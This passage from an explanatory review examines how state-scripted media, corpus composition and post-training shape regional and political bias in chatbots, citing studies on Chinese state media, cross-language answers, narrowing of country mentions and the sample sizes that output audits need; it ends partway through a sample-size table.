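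Adaptation is easiest to defend when the correct answer depends on the place and the model has the user's location. *MAPLE* tests this by asking the same question with different locations and checking whether the answer changes as it should. The advantage of training with web addresses, mentioned earlier, grew with model size. Unlike *MAPLE*, Col and Chan's test counts a changed answer as a failure, because mentioning Kiribati doesn't make a metaphor about time more correct. Col and Chan acknowledge that many services want localized answers, but they object that models use the location even when the task gives them no reason to.

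When a user doesn't give a location, the model can ask for it, but frequent questions are tiresome, especially for newcomers who may not know the official terms. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* suggests that an answer based on one country's rules should name that country at the start. The model may still guess the wrong country, but a reader in Toronto who sees "In the United States" can notice the mistake without knowing any tax law.

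## Can a slant in one country's media be traced through the corpus to a chatbot's answers?

Researchers can find a regional pattern in a large set of answers without learning which web pages, if any, it came from. To trace a slant to its source, they have to find it in a corpus, show that training on such text changes a model's answers, and then look for the same change in the chatbots people use.

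### An early attempt

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues compared text in C4 with the answers of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built from a model trained on C4. They gave UnifiedQA 294,000 multiple-choice questions, each about people from two of 15 ethnic groups. One question described an Arab woman and a Jewish woman taking classes together, and asked which was a bad driver. The questions contained no clue to the answer, so a consistent preference had to come from the model. The model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab", and both were among the most polarized groups.

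The researchers then counted positive and negative words in the C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab". In *New York Times* articles the gap was 4.5 percentage points, and in Al Jazeera articles there was none, so a corpus with a different mix of news sites might have had a smaller gap.

This is only a correlation for one pair of groups. UnifiedQA was also trained on question-and-answer datasets, which could have added their own preference, and nobody trained a second model on altered text to see whether the preference changed. Word counts can't distinguish hostile writing about Arabs from sympathetic reports about wars in Arab countries, because both contain many negative words.

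### Government scripts in an open corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues published a much longer chain of evidence in *Nature* in May 2026. Their paper, *State media control influences large language models*, follows text from the Chinese government through six studies. It uses two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a state scripts or selects. One holds 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. Newspapers print these scripts almost word for word, which makes them useful for tracing. The other collection holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

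The researchers compared both collections with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They counted two documents as a match if the documents had enough five-word sequences in common. To check the cutoff, two research assistants read pairs that barely passed it. One judged that in 86% of these pairs, text had been copied from one document to the other or from a shared source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

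About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. The share was higher among documents that contained the name of a Chinese leader or another political keyword, ranging from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the average rate. When a model answers a question about the Communist Party, it therefore draws on text with far more government wording than the Chinese part of CulturaX as a whole.

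Waight and colleagues also point out that the matches outnumber the documents from Chinese Wikipedia's website by 41 to 1. That comparison is a little unfair, because it counts copies of state media on any site, but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copies of Wikipedia articles in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

These matches show that government wording reaches a widely available corpus and survives its filtering and deduplication. They do not show whether the developers of ChatGPT or Claude trained on the same pages. A matching page also does not necessarily support the government, since a critical article that quotes a long official statement would match too. However, the two collections cover only part of what the Chinese state publishes. Match rates were higher when the researchers used articles from the state news agency Xinhua and transcripts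 of the national television news, although those sources also contain a lot of ordinary news.

### How copying hides the source

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, though this was higher than the 8% for all the Chinese documents. The ten websites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. The list of known sites was incomplete, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the text still seems to have reached the corpus indirectly.

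Waight and colleagues describe two routes into the corpus. Some websites have to carry the government's scripts, and crawlers save those pages. Standard official phrases also spread across the Chinese internet without anyone ordering each copy, which the researchers think is the more common route. Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, and many combine unrelated items on one page, which may be why so many survived deduplication.

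Suppose a ministry issues a statement, a local newspaper prints it, and a manufacturer pastes two paragraphs into the "industry news" page of its website. A crawler then saves the manufacturer's page, and nothing in the web address connects the paragraphs to the ministry. Deleting every known government and news site from CulturaX would leave about 2.7 million of the 3.1 million matching documents and would remove a great deal of ordinary news.

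The chatbot's user has even less information about where the statement came from. Someone who reads it in a party newspaper knows who published it and can discount it accordingly, but the chatbot repeats it without naming the publisher.

Copying can also give one wording an advantage over many others, because people following a script repeat the same words, while independent critics rarely do. Suppose half of the statements about a policy in a corpus repeat one official phrase, and the other half criticize the policy in ten different, equally common ways. If a model chose among whole phrases and matched the corpus, it would give the official phrase a probability of 50% and each criticism 5%. At a temperature of 0.7, the official phrase would appear in about 73% of answers, and a sampler that always chose the most likely phrase would never produce a criticism.

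### Can commercial models finish the phrases?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training corpora, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that the companies' models had memorized state-coordinated text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and about as many from other Chinese web pages. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They counted a phrase as memorized if turning the model's ending into the real one required changing fewer than 40% of the characters.

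The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. When the researchers tightened the limit to 20% of the characters, about half as many completions passed.

Official Chinese is formulaic, so a model might guess these endings without having seen them. To test this, the researchers looked up how each opening continued in a sample of CulturaX. Only 6% of the state-coordinated openings had a single ending there, compared with 44% of the others, which included standard copyright notices and disclaimers. The state-coordinated phrases should therefore have been harder to guess.

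A test with longer passages is less convincing. The researchers took three sentences at random from each of 6,499 widely reprinted scripts. For 37 of these passages, at least one model roughly reproduced the second half. Four of the five models did so for Xi's message to Vladimir Putin after a fatal plane fire in Moscow. But Xi's message to Lebanon after the 2020 explosion in Beirut contains almost the same sentences, so a model that had read other condolence messages might have produced either one.

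Together, the tests make it very unlikely that the companies had removed all state-coordinated text from their corpora. They do not measure how much remained, because the researchers deliberately chose the phrases a model would be most likely to memorize. A model that can recite a phrase also does not necessarily repeat the opinion in it when answering a question.

### Does training on scripts change the answers?

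To test the effect on answers, Waight and colleagues ran an experiment with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text:

- Scripted news articles.
- Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- Random web pages from CulturaX of similar length, excluding pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media.

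They then trained every version on the same set of mostly English instructions and answers so that it could respond to questions. Each version answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received only the instruction training, and picked the answer more favourable to China.

After training on only 6,400 scripted examples, the model won almost 80% of the comparisons, compared with the roughly half expected if the extra text had made no difference. The other two kinds of text raised its win rate by less. Answers to questions about other countries changed much less, so the training did not simply make the model more positive about everything.

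The published answers to "Is China an autocracy?" give an idea of the differences after 64,000 examples:

| Added Chinese text | The model's answer, in summary |
| --- | --- |
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy and its socialist system reflects the people's will |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
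| Random web pages | Yes, an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |

A second published example, about whether Chinese local elections are fair, doesn't follow this order. The version trained on random web pages answered that they are fair and that China has a multi-party system. The version trained on other state-controlled news mentioned problems, including that candidates need government approval.

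The experiment provides the causal evidence that Dodge and colleagues lacked, because the researchers controlled the model's training text. But scripts cannot account for the full 80%, because random web pages also produced an improvement. Some of the 80% comes from Chinese text in general, which may lean towards the government partly because censors remove criticism. The effect of scripting is the difference between the results for the scripted articles and those for the matched ones. Even that difference may partly reflect subject matter, because the researchers matched articles by broad topics such as local politics.

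A win rate also does not show how much more favourable the answers became. A win rate of 80% means only that they became more favourable in four out of five cases. If the original model calls an election "fairly free", a version that calls it "free" wins the comparison, and so does one that calls it the freest in the world. The researchers also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own, and scripted news again produced the largest rise in positive answers. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the pairwise method, but it still does not measure how positive the answers are.

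One anonymous referee, whose report *Nature* published with the article, objected that the experiment does not resemble commercial training. The referee argued that a small model trained further on almost nothing but propaganda will naturally repeat it, while commercial models see such text mixed with neutral and opposing views. Waight and colleagues replied that the experiment is only suggestive. They also noted that state-coordinated text makes up a large share of CulturaX's text on sensitive topics, and that the model received its instruction training after it was trained on the scripts.

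The referee's point still limits what can be concluded from the 80% figure. All of the added text in the main version was scripted, compared with 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Text used late in training also tends to affect a model more. The result also appeared with Llama 3.1 8B, so it does not depend on one model. It weakened when the researchers translated the instruction-training data into Chinese, so later training can offset some of what a model learns from the corpus.

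### The same question in Chinese and English

In the experiment, scripted news affected answers most when the questions were in Chinese. The effect was next largest in languages that share characters with simplified Chinese, especially traditional Chinese and Japanese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English.

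Waight and colleagues first tested this on GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They asked political questions in both languages, such as whether Xi is a dictator and whether China's parliament is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. For questions about China, the research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries and their leaders, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

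The average was 52.8% because large differences between the control questions roughly cancelled out. Most assistants preferred the Chinese-prompted answer on many of these questions and the English-prompted answer on many others. The language of a question therefore also affected answers about other countries, but not in a consistent direction.

The researchers then used LLM judges to compare answers from four models. The Chinese-prompted answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Correcting for the judges' errors with a sample of human labels hardly changed the results. For questions about Russia and North Korea, the figure ranged from 53.5% to 77.8%. Chinese state media often defends both governments, which could explain why the Chinese-prompted answers also tended to be more favourable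 to them.

The evaluators did not know the original language, so their expectations about Chinese and English answers cannot easily explain the gap. But it could come from differences in who writes Chinese and English web pages, what censors delete from them, and how many government scripts they contain. The comparison also has no neutral baseline, so unusually critical English-language news about China could produce the same gap even if the Chinese answers were balanced. The referee who criticized the training experiment pointed out that earlier studies had found political differences between languages, so the gap alone adds little to the case that state media shapes the answers.

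### Questions from real users

People rarely ask a chatbot whether a parliament is a rubber stamp, so the team repeated the test with questions that people had written themselves. The team used 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

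The researchers' blunt questions therefore did not cause the pattern, but it may not affect many conversations. Their figures from a hand-checked sample imply that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a request about Chinese politics. Nearly half of those requests were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay, and about 30% were for information or an opinion.

Users sometimes want a favourable answer. One asked about the significance of "Chinese-style modernization", an official slogan, and a student writing an essay on that question may need the official explanation. A one-sided answer would be more of a problem for another user, who asked for an evaluation of Li Keqiang, a former premier. People who share their chats with researchers may differ from other users, and the study did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

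### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap in Chinese, similar gaps should appear in other countries with little press freedom. Waight and colleagues tested this prediction on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet about each country's government, in its own language and in English. They used LLM judges to compare the answers, then checked the results against Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

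The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, while the GPT models were somewhat more critical in the local language.

Languages from countries with less press freedom did not generally produce warmer answers about the United States, so a more positive tone in some languages does not by itself explain the pattern. Replacing English with Spanish gave similar results, as did replacing it with Chinese for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet. Other measures of censorship and media freedom also gave similar results. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

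The result is still a correlation, and the group with the least press freedom contained only six countries: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam. They differ from Denmark and Finland in wealth, in how much text they have online and probably in how well the models handle their languages. The team searched the corpora for state-written text only in Chinese, so the amount in Turkmen or Urdu is unknown.

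Part of the pattern could also come from countries with a free press. Competing newspapers publish a lot of criticism of governments because readers want it, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on Danish news could therefore be critical of Denmark's government when answering in Danish. Press freedom and favourability would then be linked even if no government had scripted any articles.

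Waight and colleagues accept that none of the six studies is decisive, but argue that state influence best explains all of them. This conclusion is reasonable for China, because they found the state's text in a corpus, showed that it can change a model's answers, and found the expected difference in commercial models. They could not train a commercial model with and without that text, so how much it contributes is unknown. For the other 37 countries, the argument relies on the correlation and the analogy with China.

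### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The researchers collected the commercial models' answers between late 2023 and early 2025, and the companies have since replaced every model they tested. The team has repeated the phrase-completion test and the comparisons between languages on newer models.

Messing, a member of the team, reports that every current model tested still gives more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourability in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Like a win rate, a correlation measures how regular a pattern is, not how strongly worded the answers are. The replications come from the original team and use the same basic methods, so they share the original tests' limits.

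Newer models completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones. Larger models memorize more of their training data, so this doesn't necessarily mean that companies now train on more state media.

Messing also compared nine current models with one another in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese developer, was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. The corpus could explain this, but so could government rules on what Chinese developers' models may output.

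### Why no one has to intend it

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence they found has so far been unintentional. China's government was scripting newspapers for human readers years before ChatGPT existed, and the scripted articles in the study date from 2012 to 2022. Those articles can affect a chatbot as long as a crawler saves the pages and a developer keeps them in the training data.

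Ordinary publishing decisions make state media more likely to end up in training data. State-owned outlets can afford to give articles away, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to keep AI companies from using their work. Censorship also removes some pages that contradict the official account. A developer who collects whatever is freely available will therefore get more of the government's version, even without favouring it. The researchers' main worry is that, now that the effect is known, governments have a reason to produce such text on purpose.

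The same process can work for institutions with no political message. In a smaller study, Waight and colleagues asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccine doses. Health ministries publish these schedules in standard wording and have no reason to slant them. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the country's own timing in about 8% of cases if 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and in about 17% if 98% did. A ministry therefore had more influence when few other countries published in its language.

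Even so, American text usually had more influence on the answers. Where the two schedules differed, the models gave the American timing 51% to 69% of the time, although the questions were in the other country's language. A parent who asked in their own language was therefore more likely to get the American schedule than the one their child's doctor follows.

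## Do regional biases come from the corpus or from later training?

Waight and colleagues changed the corpus a model was trained on, kept its later training the same, and got more favourable answers about China. A corpus can therefore slant a model. How much it slants commercial chatbots is harder to establish, because they also go through post-training, for which each developer chooses its own example answers and preference judgements. Some researchers now argue that post-training is the main source of regional bias. If they are right, changing the example answers would reduce the bias more than changing which web pages a corpus contains.

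### The case for post-training

A base model and the chat model built from it share a corpus, so the corpus alone cannot explain a bias that only the chat model has. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for such biases in seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three pairs came from Western developers and four from Chinese ones.

They used forced-choice questions about disputes between two countries. In one scenario, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and that country shoots it down. The model has to pick which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. They ran 79 such scenarios in English, French and Chinese with 28 pairs of countries, naming each pair in both orders. They kept only the 31 scenarios in which the two questions usually produced opposite answers, because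 a model that picks the same country both times is probably reacting to the wording.

Scores are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Zero means no preference, and +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour. In English, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, which is not significantly different from zero. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

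| Model | Developer's country | Chat model's score | Change from base to chat | Change in base model when prompted in Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 | China | +2.91 | +3.06 | +0.13 |
| GLM 4 | China | −0.10 | +1.36 | +0.81 |
| Baichuan 2 | China | +0.17 | +0.42 | +0.32 |
| Yi 1.5 | China | −0.72 | −0.25 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3 | United States | −0.96 | about −0.75 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 4 | United States | −1.01 | about −0.75 | +0.13 |
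| Mistral 7B | France | −2.77 | −2.04 | +0.60 |

Post-training moved six of the seven models towards the developer's side, although for the Western developers this means only that the models moved away from China. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of the shifts, gives p = 0.032.

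Memorized facts about China do not seem to explain the preference. When the countries were invented, Qwen's answers most favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong and least favoured the English-sounding Bretherland, while Mistral's most favoured Bretherland. Telling Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible weakened the preference but did not remove it, reducing its score on the "more justifiable" question from +3.09 to +1.37.

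### Weak points in the comparison

Two of the base models are poor starting points. The probe works only if a model gives most of its probability to the answers "A" and "B". Mistral's base model gave them 0.04%, so its score compares two tiny probabilities. Mistral's chat model gave them only 9% in English, and Llama's chat model gave them 55%.

GLM's base model had strong preferences between countries, unlike the other base models, and post-training weakened them. Bladon and Bent could not tell whether GLM's developer had already included instructions in the base model's training data. They exclude GLM from their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but count it among the six models that shifted as expected. Without GLM and Mistral, four of the remaining five models shifted as expected, and the same t-test on the published shifts gives a p-value of about 0.17.

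Formatting can also reverse a result. Yi's chat model often opens its answer with a bracket, which hid most of its choices until the researchers supplied the bracket. Before that correction, Yi appeared to have moved towards China.

Qwen's result is much stronger than the rest, but a user reading the chat model's written answers would have seen little sign of it. When the model gave a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, it chose China only about half the time, because it tended to pick whichever country was labelled B. The probabilities still leaned towards China (+0.84).

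Bladon and Bent also accept that base models may have preferences that a forced choice does not reveal. Post-training may create a preference or make an existing one detectable with this kind of test. Their data cannot distinguish these possibilities or show whether any developer intended the result.

### Which countries models choose to write about

Post-training also changes which countries a model mentions. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) introduced CROQ, a test of 1,320 questions, such as "What traditional dances exist?", in each of 24 languages (31,680 in total). They told eight chat models to answer briefly and choose the place themselves, then used an LLM judge to list the countries in the answers.

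The models most often chose a country where the language of the question is official. Otherwise, they often chose Japan or the United States. Japan was the most common foreign choice for five models and the United States for two, while Gemini mentioned the two countries equally often.

To find out when this pattern arises, the researchers compared eight other chat models with their base versions, in English only. They measured how evenly each model spread its mentions across places, on a scale from 0 (it named only one place) to 1 (it named every place equally often). The average fell from 0.73 before post-training to 0.65 after. The paper states that evenness fell in every model, but its table shows a small rise for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.70 to 0.71.

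The changes can be traced stage by stage in the open OLMo models, because their developer also releases versions from the middle of post-training. Evenness in OLMo 2 7B fell from 0.84 to 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers, and was 0.64 at the end of post-training. In all four OLMo models tested, most or all of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, though the largest model later recovered half of its loss.

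The prompts may explain part of the difference, including some of the fall in evenness, but probably not the whole pattern. Base models do not reliably follow requests, so the researchers showed them sample questions and answers, including two answers that named a country, while the chat models got a direct request. The samples could have affected which countries the base models named. The base models also failed to give a usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions on average, compared with 13 for the chat models. When the researchers gave three OLMo chat models the base-model prompt, some counts changed, but Japan and the United States still stood out.

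The detailed counts also support Bladon and Bent. After post-training, mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models and fell in all five American and French ones. In the smallest Qwen, which Bladon and Bent also tested, mentions rose from 32 to 310. Post-training therefore made this model write about China more often and side with it more strongly in forced choices.

### The case for the corpus

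Bladon and Bent's base models provide some evidence that the bias comes from the corpus. All seven leaned further towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by between +0.06 and +0.81. Base models have had no post-training, so they must have learned this difference from their corpora. If the direction were random, all seven would agree only about one time in 64, so this pattern is more consistent than the one for developers.

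It is also much smaller. The two largest shifts come from GLM and Mistral, the two unreliable base models. The other shifts are all +0.32 or less, so they multiply the odds by less than 1.4. Claude translated the scenarios in the style of Xinhua, so the prompts may have suggested official writing more strongly than an ordinary question would.

Post-training did not clearly enlarge this language effect. The average shift under Chinese prompts was 0.20 higher in the chat models than in the base models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). Mistral's chat model moved by +2.64, but Qwen's and Baichuan's moved away from China.

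Waight and colleagues found a larger effect in their further-pretraining experiment, but they used a far larger dose of official text than ordinary corpora contain. The two results are compatible, since the usual amounts seem to have only a small effect on this probe.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models named more different countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. The rank correlation was 0.843, where 1 would mean that both measures put the languages in the same order. However, Hindi and Catalan have almost equal shares of the crawl, 0.19% and 0.17%, and the models named an average of 56 countries in Hindi and 121 in Catalan. Post-training data is probably scarce in the same languages as web text, so the correlation does not show which stage is responsible.

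Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in reasoning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets. They repeated every combination with three random seeds and tested the models for 32 biases. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. On a clustering measure with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups were loose.

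One of their results bears on Bladon and Bent's argument. In a test of belief bias, which means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base versions of OLMo and T5 both scored close to zero. After instruction training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 +0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction datasets, most versions of OLMo stayed negative and most versions of T5 stayed positive. The base model therefore largely determined the direction of the bias, even though it had shown almost none before instruction training. This means a neutral score from Qwen's base model does not rule out the corpus as a cause of the chat model's behavior.

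The experiment did not cover regional bias, and OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text. The experiment also used a light form of fine-tuning and no preference judgements, so it may understate the possible effect of a commercial developer's post-training.

### What comparing developers can show

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found that models from different developers give different answers even in the same language, so the language of the corpus does not explain everything. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how favourable its own description was.

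The researchers compared American models answering in English with Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and the Chinese models were generally more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values. In Chinese, Alibaba's model seemed more internationally oriented than Baidu's.

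Developers' choices therefore matter, but these include corpus filtering as well as post-training. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about either stage.

### Why preference training narrows answers

Post-training can make a model's output less varied even when nobody involved favours any country. One cause may be that human judges tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling*. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and found that people tended to rate an answer as more helpful when a base model gave it a higher probability.

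The effect on the trained model follows from a standard formula for preference training:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r(x,y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here π_ref is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and π\* is the probability after training. The quality of the answer is r, and α is the strength of the judges' preference for familiar text. The setting β controls how close the trained model must stay to the base model. If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1.

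In the earlier example, a model sets 72% of its stories in America, 20% in Britain and 8% in India. If all the stories are equally good and γ is 2, the shares become about 92%, 7% and 1%. A temperature of 0.5 would have the same effect, but here the change is part of the model itself.

The narrowing can go much further. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when a prompt called for an even spread across options, chat models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some prompts, the log-odds between options exceeded 14, which means odds of more than a million to one. Raising the sampling temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about a thousand to one.

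The lost variety is still partly accessible. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, they kept getting answers such as California and Texas. When they instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a list of states with probabilities, the average probabilities closely matched how often each state occurred in RedPajama, an open training corpus. A model can therefore describe a wider spread of answers than it produces when asked for just one. The match does not show that Claude recalled its training counts, because its corpus is secret and large states are mentioned more often almost everywhere.

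Sharpening does not explain the shift toward Japan. It increases the lead of whatever the base model already favours, and the base model mentioned the United States more often than Japan in six of the eight pairs that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared. Yet Japan gained on the United States in five of those six after post-training. In the largest Qwen model, mentions of the United States fell from 606 to 386, while mentions of Japan rose from 180 to 343. The shift must come from the example answers, a preference unrelated to familiarity, or the change of prompt.

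### The content of post-training data

How much variety a model loses, and when, depends on the data as well as the method. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed several versions of Olmo 3 that started from the same base model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning:

| Version of Olmo 3 | Change after example answers | Change after preference training | Change after reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
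| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Think learned from reasoning generated by only two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some of the lost variety, so training on broader examples can partly reverse the narrowing.

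Some of the loss of variety is useful, because training also removes wrong or incoherent answers. In creative writing, an LLM judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although they were about 63% less varied. For Think, the loss was larger on questions about contested values (78% on one set), where users may need a range of views.

Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' output is more varied than the human text it is compared with. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely set a model's values, and that preference training on common datasets did little to change them because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers made those answers differ strongly, preference training could override what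 the model had learned from the examples.

Post-training can also introduce new content. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A few thousand stories in which the doctor is always American could presumably have a similar effect.

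Example answers often come from other chatbots, which makes the two stages harder to separate. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the examples for Olmo 3 Instruct came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, while those for Olmo 3 Think came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. A slant in the corpus of one of those models could reach Olmo through its example answers. A researcher comparing base and chat models would then attribute the slant to post-training, even though it began in another company's corpus.

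### How both views can be right

The model may learn several regional kinds of writing from the corpus, and post-training may then select among them. The earlier formula for separating regions, p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) × p(y|x, r), also describes this if r stands for a kind of writing, such as official Chinese news. The model learns what each kind of writing contains, p(y|x, r), from the corpus. Post-training can change the weight each kind gets, p(r|x), without teaching the model anything new about China.

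Suppose a corpus contains two kinds of writing about China's disputes, official Chinese news that sides with China 95% of the time and American news that does so 5% of the time.

| Model and prompt | Weight of official Chinese news | Answers that side with China | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, English prompt | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Base model, Chinese prompt | 55% | 54.5% | +0.18 |
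| Chat model, English prompt | 90% | 86% | +1.8 |

The base model has learned two strongly opposed views, but it scores zero because they cancel out. A Chinese prompt shifts the balance slightly, as in Bladon and Bent's base models, and post-training shifts it much further. Adding scripted news to the corpus, as Waight and colleagues did, would give the official voice more weight in the base model. If the corpus contained no official news, post-training would have to teach that voice from examples instead of selecting it.

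The experiment with outdated bird names shows that such selection can happen, since training on a few old names brought out many other associations from the same era. Post-training might have a similar effect without mentioning China, if its examples were written in the tone of a government spokesperson. But none of the country studies tests this directly, and Bladon and Bent's results would look much the same if Alibaba's post-training data had simply contained many answers favourable to China.

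### An experiment to separate the causes

Separating the explanations would require changing the corpus and the post-training independently. Researchers could pretrain one model on a corpus with state-scripted news and another on the same corpus with the scripts replaced by ordinary news on the same subjects. They would then give each base model two kinds of post-training, A and B, to produce four chat models. The explanations predict different results, shown here as invented log-odds in favour of China:

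| Explanation | Scripts, post-training A | Scripts, post-training B | No scripts, post-training A | No scripts, post-training B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus alone | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Post-training alone | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Post-training selects a voice from the corpus | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results would probably show that both the corpus and later training contribute. Using three random seeds for each of the four combinations would mean training 12 chat models, and the pretraining would need several seeds too. The test would also have to work equally well on base and chat models, and include written answers as well as forced choices.

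Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different corpora but rejected it as too costly. A cheaper version would continue the pretraining of an existing base model, as Waight and colleagues did, and add a second kind of post-training. This version would probably exaggerate the effect of the scripts, because they would come late in the model's training.

Post-training A and B should differ in tone or in how they treat official sources, but neither should mention China or its disputes. If either did, a model could learn its answers about China directly from the examples, and a high score in the model without scripts would not show whether post-training had brought out a voice learned from the corpus or taught the model a new one.

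## Why can testing a model's outputs miss a bias or report a false one?

An experiment that separates the effects of the corpus from those of post-training needs a reliable way to measure bias in the finished models. An output audit can miss a bias if the auditor collects too few answers or asks too narrow a range of questions. It can also report a bias that does not exist, by chance or because the score depends on something else, such as the order of the options. Collecting more answers reduces errors due to chance, but not errors caused by the test's design.

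### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 independent answers and finds no insult to any country. If one answer in 1,000 contained an insult, the chance of finding none would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So the auditor can rule out only rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A chatbot that gives ten million such answers a day could still produce about 10,000 that contain an insult.

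Comparing two models, or two countries, often takes more data. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed from each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%.

| True rates | Answers needed from each |
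| --- | --- |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| 50% and 53% | about 4,350 |
| 1% and 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 50% and 51% | about 39,200 |

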